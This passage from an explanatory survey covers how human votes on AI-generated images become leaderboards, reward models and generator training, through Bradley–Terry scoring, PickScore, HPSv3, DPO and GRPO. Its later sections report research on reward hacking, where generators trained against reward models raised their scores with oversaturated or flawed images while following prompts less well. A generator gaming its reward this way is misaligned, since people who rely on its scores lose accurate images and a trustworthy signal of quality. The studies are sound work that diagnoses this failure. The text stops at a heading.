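Some subjects divide people more than others. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) found that people's preferences overlapped more for faces and landscapes than for artworks and architecture. Participants weren't choosing between two AI-generated images from one prompt, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that agreement on photorealistic landscapes will carry over to abstract paintings.

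Differences between groups are harder to study with the existing datasets. Wu and colleagues hired 57 people, 37 of whom were between 25 and 35 years old. Of the annotators Ma and colleagues used, 56% were women and 89% were between 18 and 40. These figures don't show whether men and women, or younger and older people, chose differently. Version 2 can't be used to find out, because its votes aren't linked to people or groups.

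At least some annotators probably read the prompts in translation, since the version 2 guidelines warn them that machine translation may garble names. If these annotators voted differently from English speakers, the cause could be culture or the wording they saw.

Measuring differences between groups also takes a lot of people. A study needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference on a single pair, such as 55% of one group choosing image A against 45% of the other. Fewer people can be enough if each judges many pairs and the researcher looks for a consistent pattern, such as one group more often choosing the image with better lighting even when it shows the wrong number of objects.

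Even a real difference of that size would be of little use for predicting an individual's vote. If 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer A, someone who knows a voter's group can guess the vote correctly only 55% of the time. The voter's own earlier choices may predict it much better.

A model of personal preference uses those earlier choices to adjust a score that is otherwise the same for everyone. For the mug pair, it might learn that one person cares three times as much about the number of objects as about the light, and that another hardly notices the number. How much this can improve predictions depends on whether people differ in taste or are just inconsistent. In the group with sixty firm supporters of A and forty of B, a general model is right 60% of the time, and a perfect personal model would be right every time. In the group where each person has a 60% chance of picking A,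 even a perfect personal model is right only 60% of the time.

Self-agreement therefore limits how accurately a personal model can predict someone's choices. If self-agreement is 80%, and everyone departs from their usual choice equally often, the best possible personal model would predict about 89% of choices correctly.

Pick-a-Pic has an average of 133 training votes per user, which could be useful for such models, but users mostly judged images from their own prompts. A model might learn that someone asks for anime portraits and apply the general taste in anime portraits, without learning how that person's taste differs from other people's. One way to check is to swap in another user's voting history from similar prompts. If the model's predictions are just as accurate, it hasn't learned anything specific to the original user.

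## Turning votes into rankings and reward models

Leaderboards and reward models must turn annotators' votes into scores even when the annotators disagree about a pair of images. A leaderboard gives one score to each generator, and a reward model gives one to each image. Both usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From a win rate to a score

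In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that X beats Y is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*x* − *y*))),

where *x* is X's score, *y* is Y's score and e is a constant, about 2.718. X and Y can be generators or images. If their scores are equal, each has a 50% chance of winning. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged.

Suppose generator X wins 70 of 100 votes against generator Y. The score difference that fits this result is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85. Many leaderboards instead use Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, X leads by 400 × log₁₀(70/30), or about 147 points.

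With a hundred votes, the 95% interval for the win rate runs from about 61% to 79%, so X's lead could be from about 78 to 230 points. A generator facing evenly matched opponents whose scores are already known needs about 18,500 votes to narrow the margin to five points either way.

Arena's text-to-image leaderboard has margins of about that size. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores from September 4, 2026, including 1261 ± 5 for nano-banana-2 and 1258 ± 4 for seedream-5.0-pro. The three-point gap is smaller than either margin, and even if it were exact, nano-banana-2 would win only 50.4% of votes between the two. Hunyuan-image-3.0 has 1151 points, 110 fewer than nano-banana-2, but by the formula it would still win about one in three votes between them.

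With more than two generators, software finds the scores that make all the recorded votes most probable. If X beats Y in 70% of votes and Y beats Z in 70%, the two score differences add up to 1.69, so the model predicts that X would beat Z 84% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. An arena can therefore rank a hundred generators without collecting many votes on every pair.

### What a single score assumes

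The 84% is a good prediction only if X's advantage carries over from one opponent to another, and it may not. For example, mug image A has lovely light and one mug too many. If a copy of A had a small scratch across the table, perhaps 90% of people would choose the clean version over the scratched one. Against B, which has flat light and the correct number of mugs, the scratch might hardly matter, and each version of A might get half the votes.

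No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits those three results. If the scratched version ties with B, the two have the same score, so the clean version must also beat B 90% of the time. The model cannot represent a flaw that decides one comparison but is irrelevant in another.

The model also treats all voters as one population. A 60–40 split gives a score difference of 0.41 whether it comes from two groups with firm, opposite tastes or from one group with a weak preference. More generally, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that if annotators differ in their preferences, pairwise votes alone can't identify how those preferences are distributed. Identifying the distribution requires rankings of three or more items.

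For example, half of one group might rank three images in the order 1, 2, 3 and the other half 3, 2, 1, while in a second group all six possible orders are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both groups, so unlinked pairwise votes look the same. But nobody in the first group likes image 2 best, while a third of the second group does. That difference would matter to someone choosing one picture for a book cover.

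### A cycle of three images

Bradley–Terry scores also can't represent circular preferences. Suppose a generator makes three more pictures for "three red mugs on a wooden table":

- Image C has five mugs in golden light.
- Image D has four mugs in pleasant light.
- Image E has three mugs in flat light.

A voter who judges by the light unless the mug counts differ by two or more will choose C over D and D over E. But C has two more mugs than E, so this voter will choose E over C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* explains such cycles as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons.

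Suppose each of those choices gets 70% of the vote. C's score would have to be higher than D's, D's higher than E's, and E's higher than C's, which is impossible. If each pair has the same number of votes, the model's best fit gives all three images the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The scores make voters look indifferent, even though every pair had a clear favorite.

A group's votes can form a cycle even if no member's preferences are circular. If a third of voters rank the images C, D, E, another third D, E, C, and the rest E, C, D, then two-thirds prefer C to D, two-thirds prefer D to E, and two-thirds prefer E to C.

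A stricter test than looking for cycles is to compare win rates. If C beats D and D beats E, each at least half the time, then C must beat E at least as often as the larger of those two rates. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) calls this condition strong stochastic transitivity. Every Bradley–Terry model satisfies it, but the scratched copy of A violates it without creating a cycle.

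That paper tested the choices of language models and found significant violations for every combination of model and dataset, even after controlling for effects such as the order of the options. In one example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

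To measure how often people's image choices form cycles, a researcher would have to show the same people all three pairs from a set of three images, preferably more than once. A person who picks at random will produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. Pick-a-Pic can't supply this evidence because its app discards the losing image after each vote, and moral choices by language models can't supply it either.

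### Models that allow cycles

An alternative is to score the pair instead of each image. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which is about language models, describes a General Preference Model that does this. Swapping the two items changes the sign of the score, so if C against D scores 0.87, D against C scores −0.87. The usual formula then turns the score into a probability.

A simple version shows how this permits a cycle. Images C, D and E sit at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock on a clock face, and a pair's score is the sine of the clockwise angle from the first image to the second. The angle is 120 degrees from C to D, from D to E and from E back to C, so each of those pairs scores 0.87, which gives the first image a 70% chance of winning, as in the mug example.

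With such preferences, there may no longer be a best image. Researchers can still train a generator on them by treating the task as a game between two generators. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator against its own previous version. In theory, training ends at a Nash equilibrium, where no competing generator can win more than half the time. For the three mug pictures, the generator would then produce each one a third of the time.

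Their experiment doesn't test whether people have circular preferences, though. For each prompt, the generator made eight images and five scoring models ranked them. The images with the best and worst average ranks became the winner and loser of a training pair. Average ranks always put the eight images in order, perhaps with ties, so they can't form a cycle.

With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the method beat the original generator in 78.5% of comparisons, against 74.8% for a similar, older method that assumes Bradley–Terry. Both figures are averages over the five scoring models that had chosen the training pairs. The new method is equivalent to the older one at one extreme of its settings, so the gain seems to come from keeping each new version of the generator close to the previous version as well as to the original.

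### How PickScore learns from a vote

A leaderboard can't score a new image that nobody has voted on. A reward model can, because it calculates the score from the prompt and the image. PickScore, which Kirstain and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic votes, is a fairly simple example. It processes one vote as follows:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and an image encoder turns each of the two images into a list of the same length. Both encoders come from CLIP-H, which was already good at matching pictures with captions.
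2. For each image, PickScore multiplies the numbers in the prompt's list by the matching numbers in the image's list, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by a learned constant. This is the image's score.
3. A softmax turns the two scores into probabilities. The probability for image A is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*), where *a* and *b* are the scores. This is the Bradley–Terry formula in another form.
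4. A loss function measures how far the probabilities are from the recorded vote, and training adjusts the encoders to reduce the loss.

The target is 1 for the chosen image and 0 for the other, or one half for each if the user declared a tie. The loss is the sum, over both images, of

target × ln(target / predicted probability),

where a target of 0 adds nothing. Suppose PickScore gives mug image A 21.85 and B 21.00. The difference is 0.85, so the predicted probabilities are 70% and 30%.

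| Recorded answer | Loss | Effect of training on the score difference |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred | −ln 0.7 = 0.36 | Widens it, with strength 0.3 |
| B preferred | −ln 0.3 = 1.20 | Narrows it, with strength 0.7 |
| Tie | 0.09 | Narrows it, with strength 0.2 |

Each vote pushes the score difference between the two images with a strength equal to the gap between the target and the predicted probability. If 70 of 100 people choose A and 30 choose B, the pushes cancel out when the model predicts a 70% chance of choosing A (70 × 0.3 = 30 × 0.7), which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.85. The loss can therefore recover the 70–30 split from individual votes, even though each vote records only one choice.

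Kirstain and colleagues also weight each vote in inverse proportion to how often its prompt appears in the data, so a prompt with fifty votes has the same total influence as a prompt with one. This stops a few popular prompts from dominating the training, but a careless vote on the single-vote prompt counts fifty times as much as a vote on the popular one.

Training took less than an hour on eight graphics processors. It used 512,000 votes (4,000 steps of 128 votes each), less than one pass through the 583,747 in the training set.

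The loss compares only images with the same prompt, so scores for different prompts can't be reliably compared. If PickScore added five points to every image's score for prompts about cats, the differences within each pair would stay the same, and so would the loss. A cat picture with a score of 24 therefore isn't necessarily better than a mug picture with 21.85. Comparing two generators' average scores still makes sense if both use the same prompts, because anything PickScore adds for a prompt is added to both. In the test of nine generators on photo captions, PickScore had a correlation of 0.917 with people's ranking, compared with −0.90 for FID.

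### A spread of scores in HPSv3

Ma and colleagues replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model (one that takes in both images and text). Their model, HPSv3, gives each image a bell curve of possible scores, with a mean and a spread, instead of a single score. To predict a vote, it averages the Bradley–Terry probability over all the scores the two images might have.

Suppose image A's mean score is three points higher than B's. With no spread, A has a 95% chance of winning, and the loss is 3.05 if the annotator chose B. If each curve has a spread (standard deviation) of two points, A's chance falls to about 81%, and the loss for a vote for B falls to about 1.7. One odd vote therefore has less effect on training when the scores are uncertain, though the loss for a vote for A is higher.

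HPSv3 gives each image a single spread, but how much people disagree depends on which two images they are comparing. They may be divided about A against B but unanimous about A against a blurry mess. If HPSv3 gives A a wide spread to account for the first result, its prediction for the second also becomes less certain. *EditReward* (2025), a reward model for edited images, gives each image a separate curve for each of two qualities. An image's score can therefore be uncertain on one quality but not the other, but that uncertainty still can't vary with the image it is compared against.

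The spread is meant to handle inconsistent annotation, but Ma and colleagues trained on paid comparisons only if "inter-annotator confidence" exceeded 95%. They don't define the term. If it means the share of votes for the winner, only unanimous pairs qualify, because even 18 votes out of 19 is 94.7%. If it means the probability that most people prefer the winner, a vote of 8 to 1 or 14 to 5 would pass under a standard calculation. Either way, few close votes would remain. The training set also includes choices by individual Midjourney users, which probably contain more disagreement, but with one choice per user there is no vote share to measure it.

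### Dropping contested pairs or keeping the vote shares

Leaving out contested pairs reduces noise in the labels. If 55% of people prefer A, a label from one random person will contradict the majority 45% of the time, so it is weak evidence of which image most people prefer. A team with plenty of votes may reasonably use its computing time on clearer pairs.

But it also removes many of the pairs that show how people trade off one quality against another. A model trained only on easy pairs can become very accurate on other easy pairs while its choice on the mug pair remains close to arbitrary.

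The reward model also becomes overconfident. When every label for a type of pair favors the same image, there are no opposing votes to penalize a larger score difference, so the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, from 0.36 at a predicted probability of 70% to 0.05 at 95% and 0.01 at 99%.

The alternative is a soft label, which uses the vote shares as the target, so a 70–30 pair has targets of 0.7 and 0.3. A prediction of 70% has a loss of zero, while a prediction of 90% has a loss of 0.15. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when annotators systematically disagree, this distribution is a much better target than any single person's vote. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) adds that soft labels can preserve legitimate disagreement, which suits subjective questions such as which picture someone likes.

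A soft label can also include ties. In one of the text datasets in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), a tie counts as half a vote for each side. The soft label then doesn't show how many people had no preference, and neither do votes collected without a tie button.

With few votes per pair, the vote shares are unreliable. If 70% of people prefer A, three random voters will be unanimous 37% of the time, and the soft label will be as extreme as a hard one. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared ways of handling this on CIFAR-10H, a collection of small pictures that many people had sorted into categories. One method was to train the model on individual votes, using a different one on each pass through the data, instead of averaging them. This worked better than soft labels when there were few votes per picture, and equally well when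 there were many.

Nobody in that experiment was choosing a favorite picture, so the result may not carry over. Still, it's a good reason to store every vote separately. A team can then calculate the shares later, which it couldn't do from a file that records only "A wins".

Data cleaning can also remove disagreement before training starts. *Z-Reward* (2026) trains on the distribution of scores people gave each image under detailed written criteria, but first drops the highest and lowest scores. If five people give an image 1, 4, 4, 4 and 5, only the three 4s remain. The 1 may have been a mistake, or it may have come from the only person who noticed an error in the image, such as an extra mug.

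### The Arena reward model

In October 2026, Ban and colleagues described a reward model trained on about five million votes, far more than PickScore or HPSv3 was trained on. Visitors to Arena cast the votes between April 2025 and June 2026, on images from more than 100 generators.

The researchers first removed careless voters and low-quality prompts. If "careless" included people who often disagreed with the majority, this filter would have the same drawback as the entry tests for paid raters.

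The model starts from Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters. For each vote, it processes the prompt with one image and then the prompt with the other. One added layer turns the model's internal state at the end of each sequence into a single score, and the Bradley–Terry loss compares the two scores. Training makes one pass through the votes, in batches of about a thousand. Since the model processes each image separately, an image's score doesn't depend on the image it is paired with, and a flaw such as a scratch on a table lowers the score by the same amount in every pair.

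During training, the researchers made small random changes to every image. They changed brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5% and hue by up to 2.5%, and added noise to each pixel with a standard deviation of 0.5% of the full range, or about one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

These changes make tiny differences in color an unreliable clue. If winning images from one popular generator were always 2% brighter, a model trained without these changes might learn to reward the extra brightness. Kao and colleagues mention brightness, contrast and saturation among the superficial features that a generator can exploit to raise its score. But the changes are too small to hide the difference between warm light and flat light, so the model can still learn that voters like warm light.

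Ban and colleagues judge the model mainly by the generators they trained with it, which improved when the model was trained on more votes. This test is useful, but it doesn't measure how often the model correctly predicts a new vote.

### How accurate reward models are now

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested several reward models on votes from the *ImageReward* dataset. They also tested whether the models could read an image correctly by showing each one an image with two captions, such as one with the correct count and one with a wrong count, and checking which caption got the higher score. Guessing would score 50% in every column.

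| Model | Predicting votes | Choosing the right caption (average of eight tests) | Counting (one of the eight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 68.2% | 57.8% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 63.8% | 52.8% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 66.3% | 56.2% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, not trained on votes | 56.6% | 89.4% | 70.5% |

The scores in the first column are low partly because no model could get close to 100% on these pairs. The dataset's figures suggest that two annotators agree on about 65% of them, which would limit any model to about 77%, by the same calculation as in the previous section. HPSv3's higher scores on other datasets, mentioned earlier, aren't directly comparable, because accuracy also depends on how easy the pairs are.

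The other columns are more worrying for anyone who wants a reward model to notice when an image shows the wrong number of objects. On this counting test, PickScore was barely better than guessing. HPSv3 did better but was still wrong more than a third of the time. HPSv3 was right 87.2% of the time on another test, with counts up to ten, so its accuracy varies between tests.

Su and colleagues conclude that training on votes makes vision-language models worse at reading images. The two images in a pair usually differ in beauty as well as accuracy, so a model can predict many votes from beauty alone, and the training does little to preserve its ability to count. HPSv3 scores 12.9 points lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but this is imperfect evidence because Ma and colleagues say they started from the older Qwen2-VL. Su and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen model on votes themselves and saw the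 same decline, which makes their conclusion fairly convincing.

To fix this, they add training pairs that have one image and two captions. Given a picture of three mugs, the model must score "three red mugs" above "four red mugs". Both captions go with the same image, so the model can't use the lighting to choose between them. When these pairs made up about 24% of the training data, a small model predicted 66.3% of the votes, close to HPSv3. It also read images much better than the other models trained on votes.

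### Does reasoning help?

Many newer reward models write out their reasoning before giving a score. *RationalRewards* (2026) argues for written explanations instead of a bare number. *Think Before You Score* (2026) describes a model that first writes criteria for each prompt, then assesses the image against them and scores it. The paper reports strong results on benchmarks for image generation and editing.

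Su and colleagues found less encouraging results for two models they call reasoning-oriented, VQAScore and UnifiedReward. Both were better than most reward models at reading images but worse at predicting people's votes. VQAScore fits the label only loosely, since it uses the probability of an answer and doesn't write an argument. The last row of the table shows a similar gap in a model that wasn't trained on votes, which was the best at choosing captions and the worst at predicting preferences.

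These results are compatible. Reasoning can help a model establish that there are four mugs in the picture, but the model still has to learn from votes how much people mind. If many voters never counted the mugs, a model that always counts them may predict those votes less accurately. Whether reasoning helps therefore depends partly on whether the goal is to predict unguided choices or to catch mistakes that voters miss.

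Reasoning is also slow. Ban and colleagues train a generator for 150 steps, each of which produces 1,152 images to score. A reward model that wrote 300 words of reasoning per image would write about 52 million words over the whole run.

*Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) avoids this overhead for edited images. Its model is trained both to rank images, using HPSv3's loss, and to write critiques, but it then scores images without writing anything. GPT-5 wrote the 200,000 training critiques to match scores already in the data, so a critique can explain a score sensibly without giving the annotator's actual reason.

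## Training a generator on votes alone

Developers use preference data to improve a generator's pictures in three main ways. They can select the best of several finished images, train the generator on pairs of images, or train it by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Selection changes the output least, and reinforcement learning can change it most.

### Picking the best of many images

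Selection leaves the generator itself as it is:

1. The generator makes several images from one prompt, each with a different seed.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The user sees only the image with the highest score.

In 2023, people preferred images selected by PickScore to ordinary images 71.4% of the time, an early success for preference data. Because the judges were people rather than another scoring model, this is fairly good evidence that the selected images were more appealing.

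Looking through more images brings smaller and smaller gains. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 images scores about 1.8 standard deviations above average, and the best of 100 about 2.5.

Selection also limits the damage that a faulty reward model can do. Suppose one in 10,000 generated images is a garish mess that gets a very high score. A user who is shown the best of 16 images will see such a mess at most 16 times in 10,000, because the reward model can only select from what the generator produces.

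For the same reason, selection can't supply what the generator rarely makes or improve a quality that the reward model doesn't measure. If half the generator's images show the right number of mugs, and the score depends only on the light, about half the selected images will have the right number, whether they are chosen from 16 images or 1,600. Making 16 images for every one that the user sees also takes about 16 times as much computing, whereas training the generator does most of the extra computing in advance.

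### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a generator on pairs of images, each with a recorded winner and loser. It doesn't need a reward model if people have already voted on the pairs. It does need a frozen copy of the original generator for comparison. Each pair goes through four steps:

1. Software adds noise to both images.
2. The generator in training and the frozen copy each predict the noise, and the software measures their errors.
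3. The software calculates how much lower the trained generator's error is than the frozen copy's, first for the winner and then for the loser.
4. Training adjusts the generator to make this reduction larger for the winner than for the loser.

In the version used by Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, the loss for one pair is

−ln σ(β × (error reduction on winner − error reduction on loser)),

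where σ(*x*) is 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The setting β controls how closely the generator stays to the frozen copy.

At the start, the two generators are identical, so both reductions are zero and the loss is 0.69. With Shen and colleagues' default β of 2,000, the loss drops to 0.31 if the error on the winner falls from 0.1000 to 0.0995 and the error on the loser doesn't change. With a larger β, the loss would level off after a smaller change, so moving further from the original would lower it less.

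The loss depends only on the difference between the two reductions. It would also be 0.31 if the error on the winner rose by 0.0010 and the error on the loser rose by 0.0015. The generator would have become worse at modeling both images, but the loss would still have fallen.

A vote also doesn't record why the person chose an image, so training on a vote for mug image A reinforces both the warm light and the fourth mug.

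Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2024) adapted DPO to diffusion models in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Stable Diffusion XL on about 851,000 pairs from a later release of Pick-a-Pic, then asked people to compare its images with those of the original model. On general preference, the newly trained model won about 70% of the time on one set of prompts and about 65% on another. On the first set, its win rate was about the same when people judged visual appeal without considering the prompt, and when they judged how well the images matched the prompt.

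The improvement in prompt alignment is encouraging, because training on votes could have made the images prettier but less accurate. Some of it may be a halo effect, if the same people answered all three questions about a pair. Stable Diffusion XL also dates from 2023 and had plenty of room to improve in both respects, so a stronger generator may not improve as much.

The pairs can come from a reward model instead of people. Shen and colleagues tested this on inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. They made 16 candidates for each task and used the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest as the winner and loser. They repeated this with nine public reward models and had GPT-4 rate the results.

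Training the inpainting generator BrushNet on pairs whose winners were chosen by PickScore raised GPT-4's average rating on one benchmark from 79.4 to 82.7. Training on pairs with randomly chosen winners gave 79.2, so the improvement came from the labels and not from the extra training.

The results with HPSv2, the scoring model from Wu and colleagues, were more worrying. As Shen and colleagues added candidates and training pairs, the trained generators scored higher on four reward models, including HPSv2 itself, but GPT-4's ratings fell markedly in the later stages. GPT-4 isn't a person either, so its lower ratings may mean that people would have liked the images less, but they don't prove it.

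### Reinforcement learning

In DPO, the pairs usually stay fixed. In reinforcement learning, the generator keeps making new images and training on their scores. A common version is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, describe how it works for image generators:

1. The generator makes a group of images from one prompt. Wang and colleagues used eight.
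2. A reward model scores each image.
3. Software subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each image an "advantage", which is positive for images that scored above average.
4. Training makes images with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. A limit on each update and a penalty for moving away from the original generator hold the changes back.
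5. The changed generator makes new images, and the process repeats.

Reinforcement learning is so powerful because it repeats. Choosing from 16 images makes any one image at most 16 times as likely to appear, but reinforcement learning has no such limit. If each round only doubled the odds of the garish image above, it would make up most of the generator's output after 14 rounds. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original generator would slow this down, along with useful changes.

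### Higher scores and worse pictures

Reward hacking occurs when a generator learns to raise its reward score without making images that people would judge better. Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained the generator FLUX.1-dev with the reward model HPSv2. The score kept rising, but around step 160 the images became severely oversaturated. When they used UnifiedReward instead, the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

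They also compared the HPSv2-trained generator with the original on several other measures:

| Measure | Original | Trained on HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| Aesthetics predictor | 6.13 | 6.20 |
| Following prompts, overall | 61.3% | 58.8% |
| Requested style | 83.9% | 75.2% |
| Counting objects | 71.6% | 62.8% |

The first three rows give scores from models that were not used in the training, and Wang and colleagues treat them as independent measures of quality. All three scores rose, so a developer who checked only these would have concluded that the training had worked. But the generator had become worse at following prompts, and its counting accuracy had fallen by almost nine percentage points. Scoring models can evidently miss the same faults, so agreement among them is weak evidence that people would agree too.

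In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) saw similar oversaturation when they trained the generator Janus-Pro with HPSv2. They also found warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. These structural faults appeared with every reward they tried, including one based on software that detects objects, so the faults aren't specific to rewards that come from human votes.

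To see why the rewards didn't prevent this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs in which one image had visible artifacts and the other had none. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs (53%), which is no better than chance given a margin of error of about seven points. An aesthetics predictor did so in only 84 pairs (42%), which is worse than chance. ImageReward did better, scoring the clean image higher in 133 pairs and tying in 7, but it still scored the flawed image higher in 62.

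A weak generator can apparently improve overall even when it learns flaws from a reward model. After training on HPSv2, Janus-Pro's scores on the WISE benchmark rose from 0.36 to 0.45 for realism, from 0.38 to 0.61 for aesthetic quality, and from 0.24 to 0.30 for consistency with the prompt.

In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 800,000 comparisons from Human Preference Dataset v3. They found that a generator trained against it for a long time could add unrequested objects to images or change their style.

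Liu and colleagues' main test was shorter, at 150 steps, and used a different method, which calculates directly from the reward model how to change the generator to raise the score. They kept PickScore out of the training and used it as a check. PickScore rose along with the reward, and they saw no obvious hacking early on. But PickScore also rose for Wang and colleagues' HPSv2-trained generator, which had become worse at counting, so this check can miss serious problems.

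### The votes or the model of them

These failures could come from what people voted for, from the reward model's imperfect summary of the votes, or from the way training uses the scores.

A perfect reward model wouldn't prevent all of them. Suppose the made-up weights from earlier, 1.5 for attractive lighting and 0.5 for the right number of objects, describe the voters exactly. Suppose also that training gives attractive lighting to 30 more images in every 100, but the wrong number of objects to 40 more. The average score rises by 0.3 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.25. The generator gets worse at counting even though the reward model is accurate, because the voters give more weight to lighting and the developer trains only on their votes.

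The oversaturated images are harder to blame on voters, who had probably seen few images like them. In Pick-a-Pic, images made with a higher guidance scale, which tends to strengthen color, usually won. A reward model could learn from such votes that more color is better, and give high scores to images far more colorful than any that people had judged. Reinforcement learning would then push the generator toward those images because they score highest.

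Shen and colleagues found another sign that reward models don't simply reproduce human taste. In their inpainting results, HPSv2 favored bright light, vivid color and rich detail, while PickScore favored dim light, muted color and plain compositions. Both models started from CLIP and were trained on human choices, so these opposite preferences can't both describe what people generally like.

Only HPSv2's annotators had guidelines that put beauty first, so differences between the two sets of votes may explain some of the contrast. But a preference for muted color is hard to reconcile with the guidance-scale result from Pick-a-Pic. This mismatch suggests that the model is at least partly responsible.

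The effect also depended on the generator. For BrushNet, which already made vivid images, training on PickScore's pairs lowered the average HPSv2 score on one benchmark from 27.51 to 27.32. For FLUX.1 Fill, which made plainer images, training on either scorer's pairs raised the other's score. Training on HPSv2's pairs made BrushNet's images look garish but improved those of FLUX.1 Fill. Shen and colleagues identified these biases only for inpainting, by looking at sample images, and the biases may differ when a generator makes a whole picture.

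Wang and colleagues blame much of the problem on how GRPO uses the scores. Suppose four images score 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the tiny standard deviation, which gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give the same advantages, so a trivial difference can affect the generator as much as a large one.

Their alternative is to compare every pair of images in the group and use each image's win rate as its reward. In one test they kept UnifiedReward but converted its scores into win rates, which largely stopped the drift towards dark images. Since the reward model was the same, the way training used its scores must have been part of the problem.

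The explanation for the improvement isn't fully convincing, though, because win rates also ignore the size of the differences. The four images above would have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which lead to the same four advantages as before.

Win rates reduce how much training rewards an extreme image. Suppose one image in a group of eight scores far above the other seven, whose scores are close together but not tied. Its advantage would be about 2.65 with ordinary scores and 1.53 with win rates. Training may therefore push the generator less strongly toward ever more extreme images.

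For following prompts, the choice of reward model mattered more than converting scores into win rates. Converting UnifiedReward's scores raised the overall result on Wang and colleagues' benchmark from 63.6% to 64.3%, while using a reward model built to compare two images directly raised it to 69.5%.

Random mistakes seem less harmful than consistent ones. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the pairwise results during training, the final score fell only from 69.5% to 67.9%. They say people usually disagree about images at roughly that rate, but annotators often disagree on 20–35% of pairs, so the test was fairly mild. Random errors also tend to cancel out over many images, whereas a bias towards bright color pushes the generator in the same direction every time.

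### Arena's preference-only runs

Most of these experiments used older generators or an older reward model. Ban and colleagues trained two recent generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4, on preferences alone, using either PickScore or their Arena reward model.

At each step, the generator made 24 images for each of 48 prompts. The training method, DiffusionNFT, then added noise to these images and trained the generator towards those that scored well for their prompt and away from those that scored badly. The researchers saved a version every 30 steps, up to step 150, and compared each with the untrained generator on 1,000 prompts from Arena users. These are the win rates of the best versions, as judged by two language models:

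| Generator and reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, Arena reward model | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| FLUX.2-dev, PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Ideogram 4, Arena reward model | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| Ideogram 4, PickScore | 33.4% | 40.3% |

A generator that hadn't changed would win 50% of comparisons. The best result from Gemini, 50.7%, has a margin of error of almost three points, so it is consistent with no improvement. The figure is also slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the best of five versions using the same prompts they used for the reported result.

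The two judges disagree about which reward worked better for FLUX.2-dev, so the table doesn't show which one did. Both rated Ideogram 4 worse after training, even though those runs included a separate reward for correct lettering. Ban and colleagues added that reward because training had been damaging the generator's ability to write text in images. Each result comes from a single training run, and another run might give a somewhat different figure.

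For FLUX.2-dev, Gemini also judged faithfulness and aesthetics separately. With either reward, the trained versions won fewer than half of the comparisons on faithfulness, and their win rate kept falling as training continued. With the Arena reward model, they won about half or more of the comparisons on aesthetics. The lighting example predicts this pattern. Ban and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a single score lets gains on easier qualities such as beauty make up for losses in faithfulness.

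On 791 generally simpler prompts from another benchmark, the preference-only version of FLUX.2-dev won 52.7% of comparisons. Simple prompts leave fewer details to get wrong, so training for looks may do less harm on them.

The judges, however, had written criteria. Their instructions put faithfulness to the prompt first, followed by the quality of any text in the image and the overall technical and aesthetic quality. They judged each pair twice, with the images in opposite orders, and split verdicts counted as half a win. The procedure is careful, but it records the choices of a machine following criteria. An Arena visitor who doesn't count the mugs might prefer the image that Gemini marked down for having four.

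Ban and colleagues put trained generators on Arena for people to vote on, but only versions that were also trained with rewards based on stated criteria. They report no human votes on the preference-only versions, so it isn't known whether people would also have found them worse.

A live vote would help show what went wrong. If visitors preferred the preference-only images, the Arena reward model would have predicted their choices well, and unguided voters would be accepting or not noticing the loss of faithfulness. If visitors rejected the images, the generator would have been exploiting errors in the reward model.

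### Signs to watch during training

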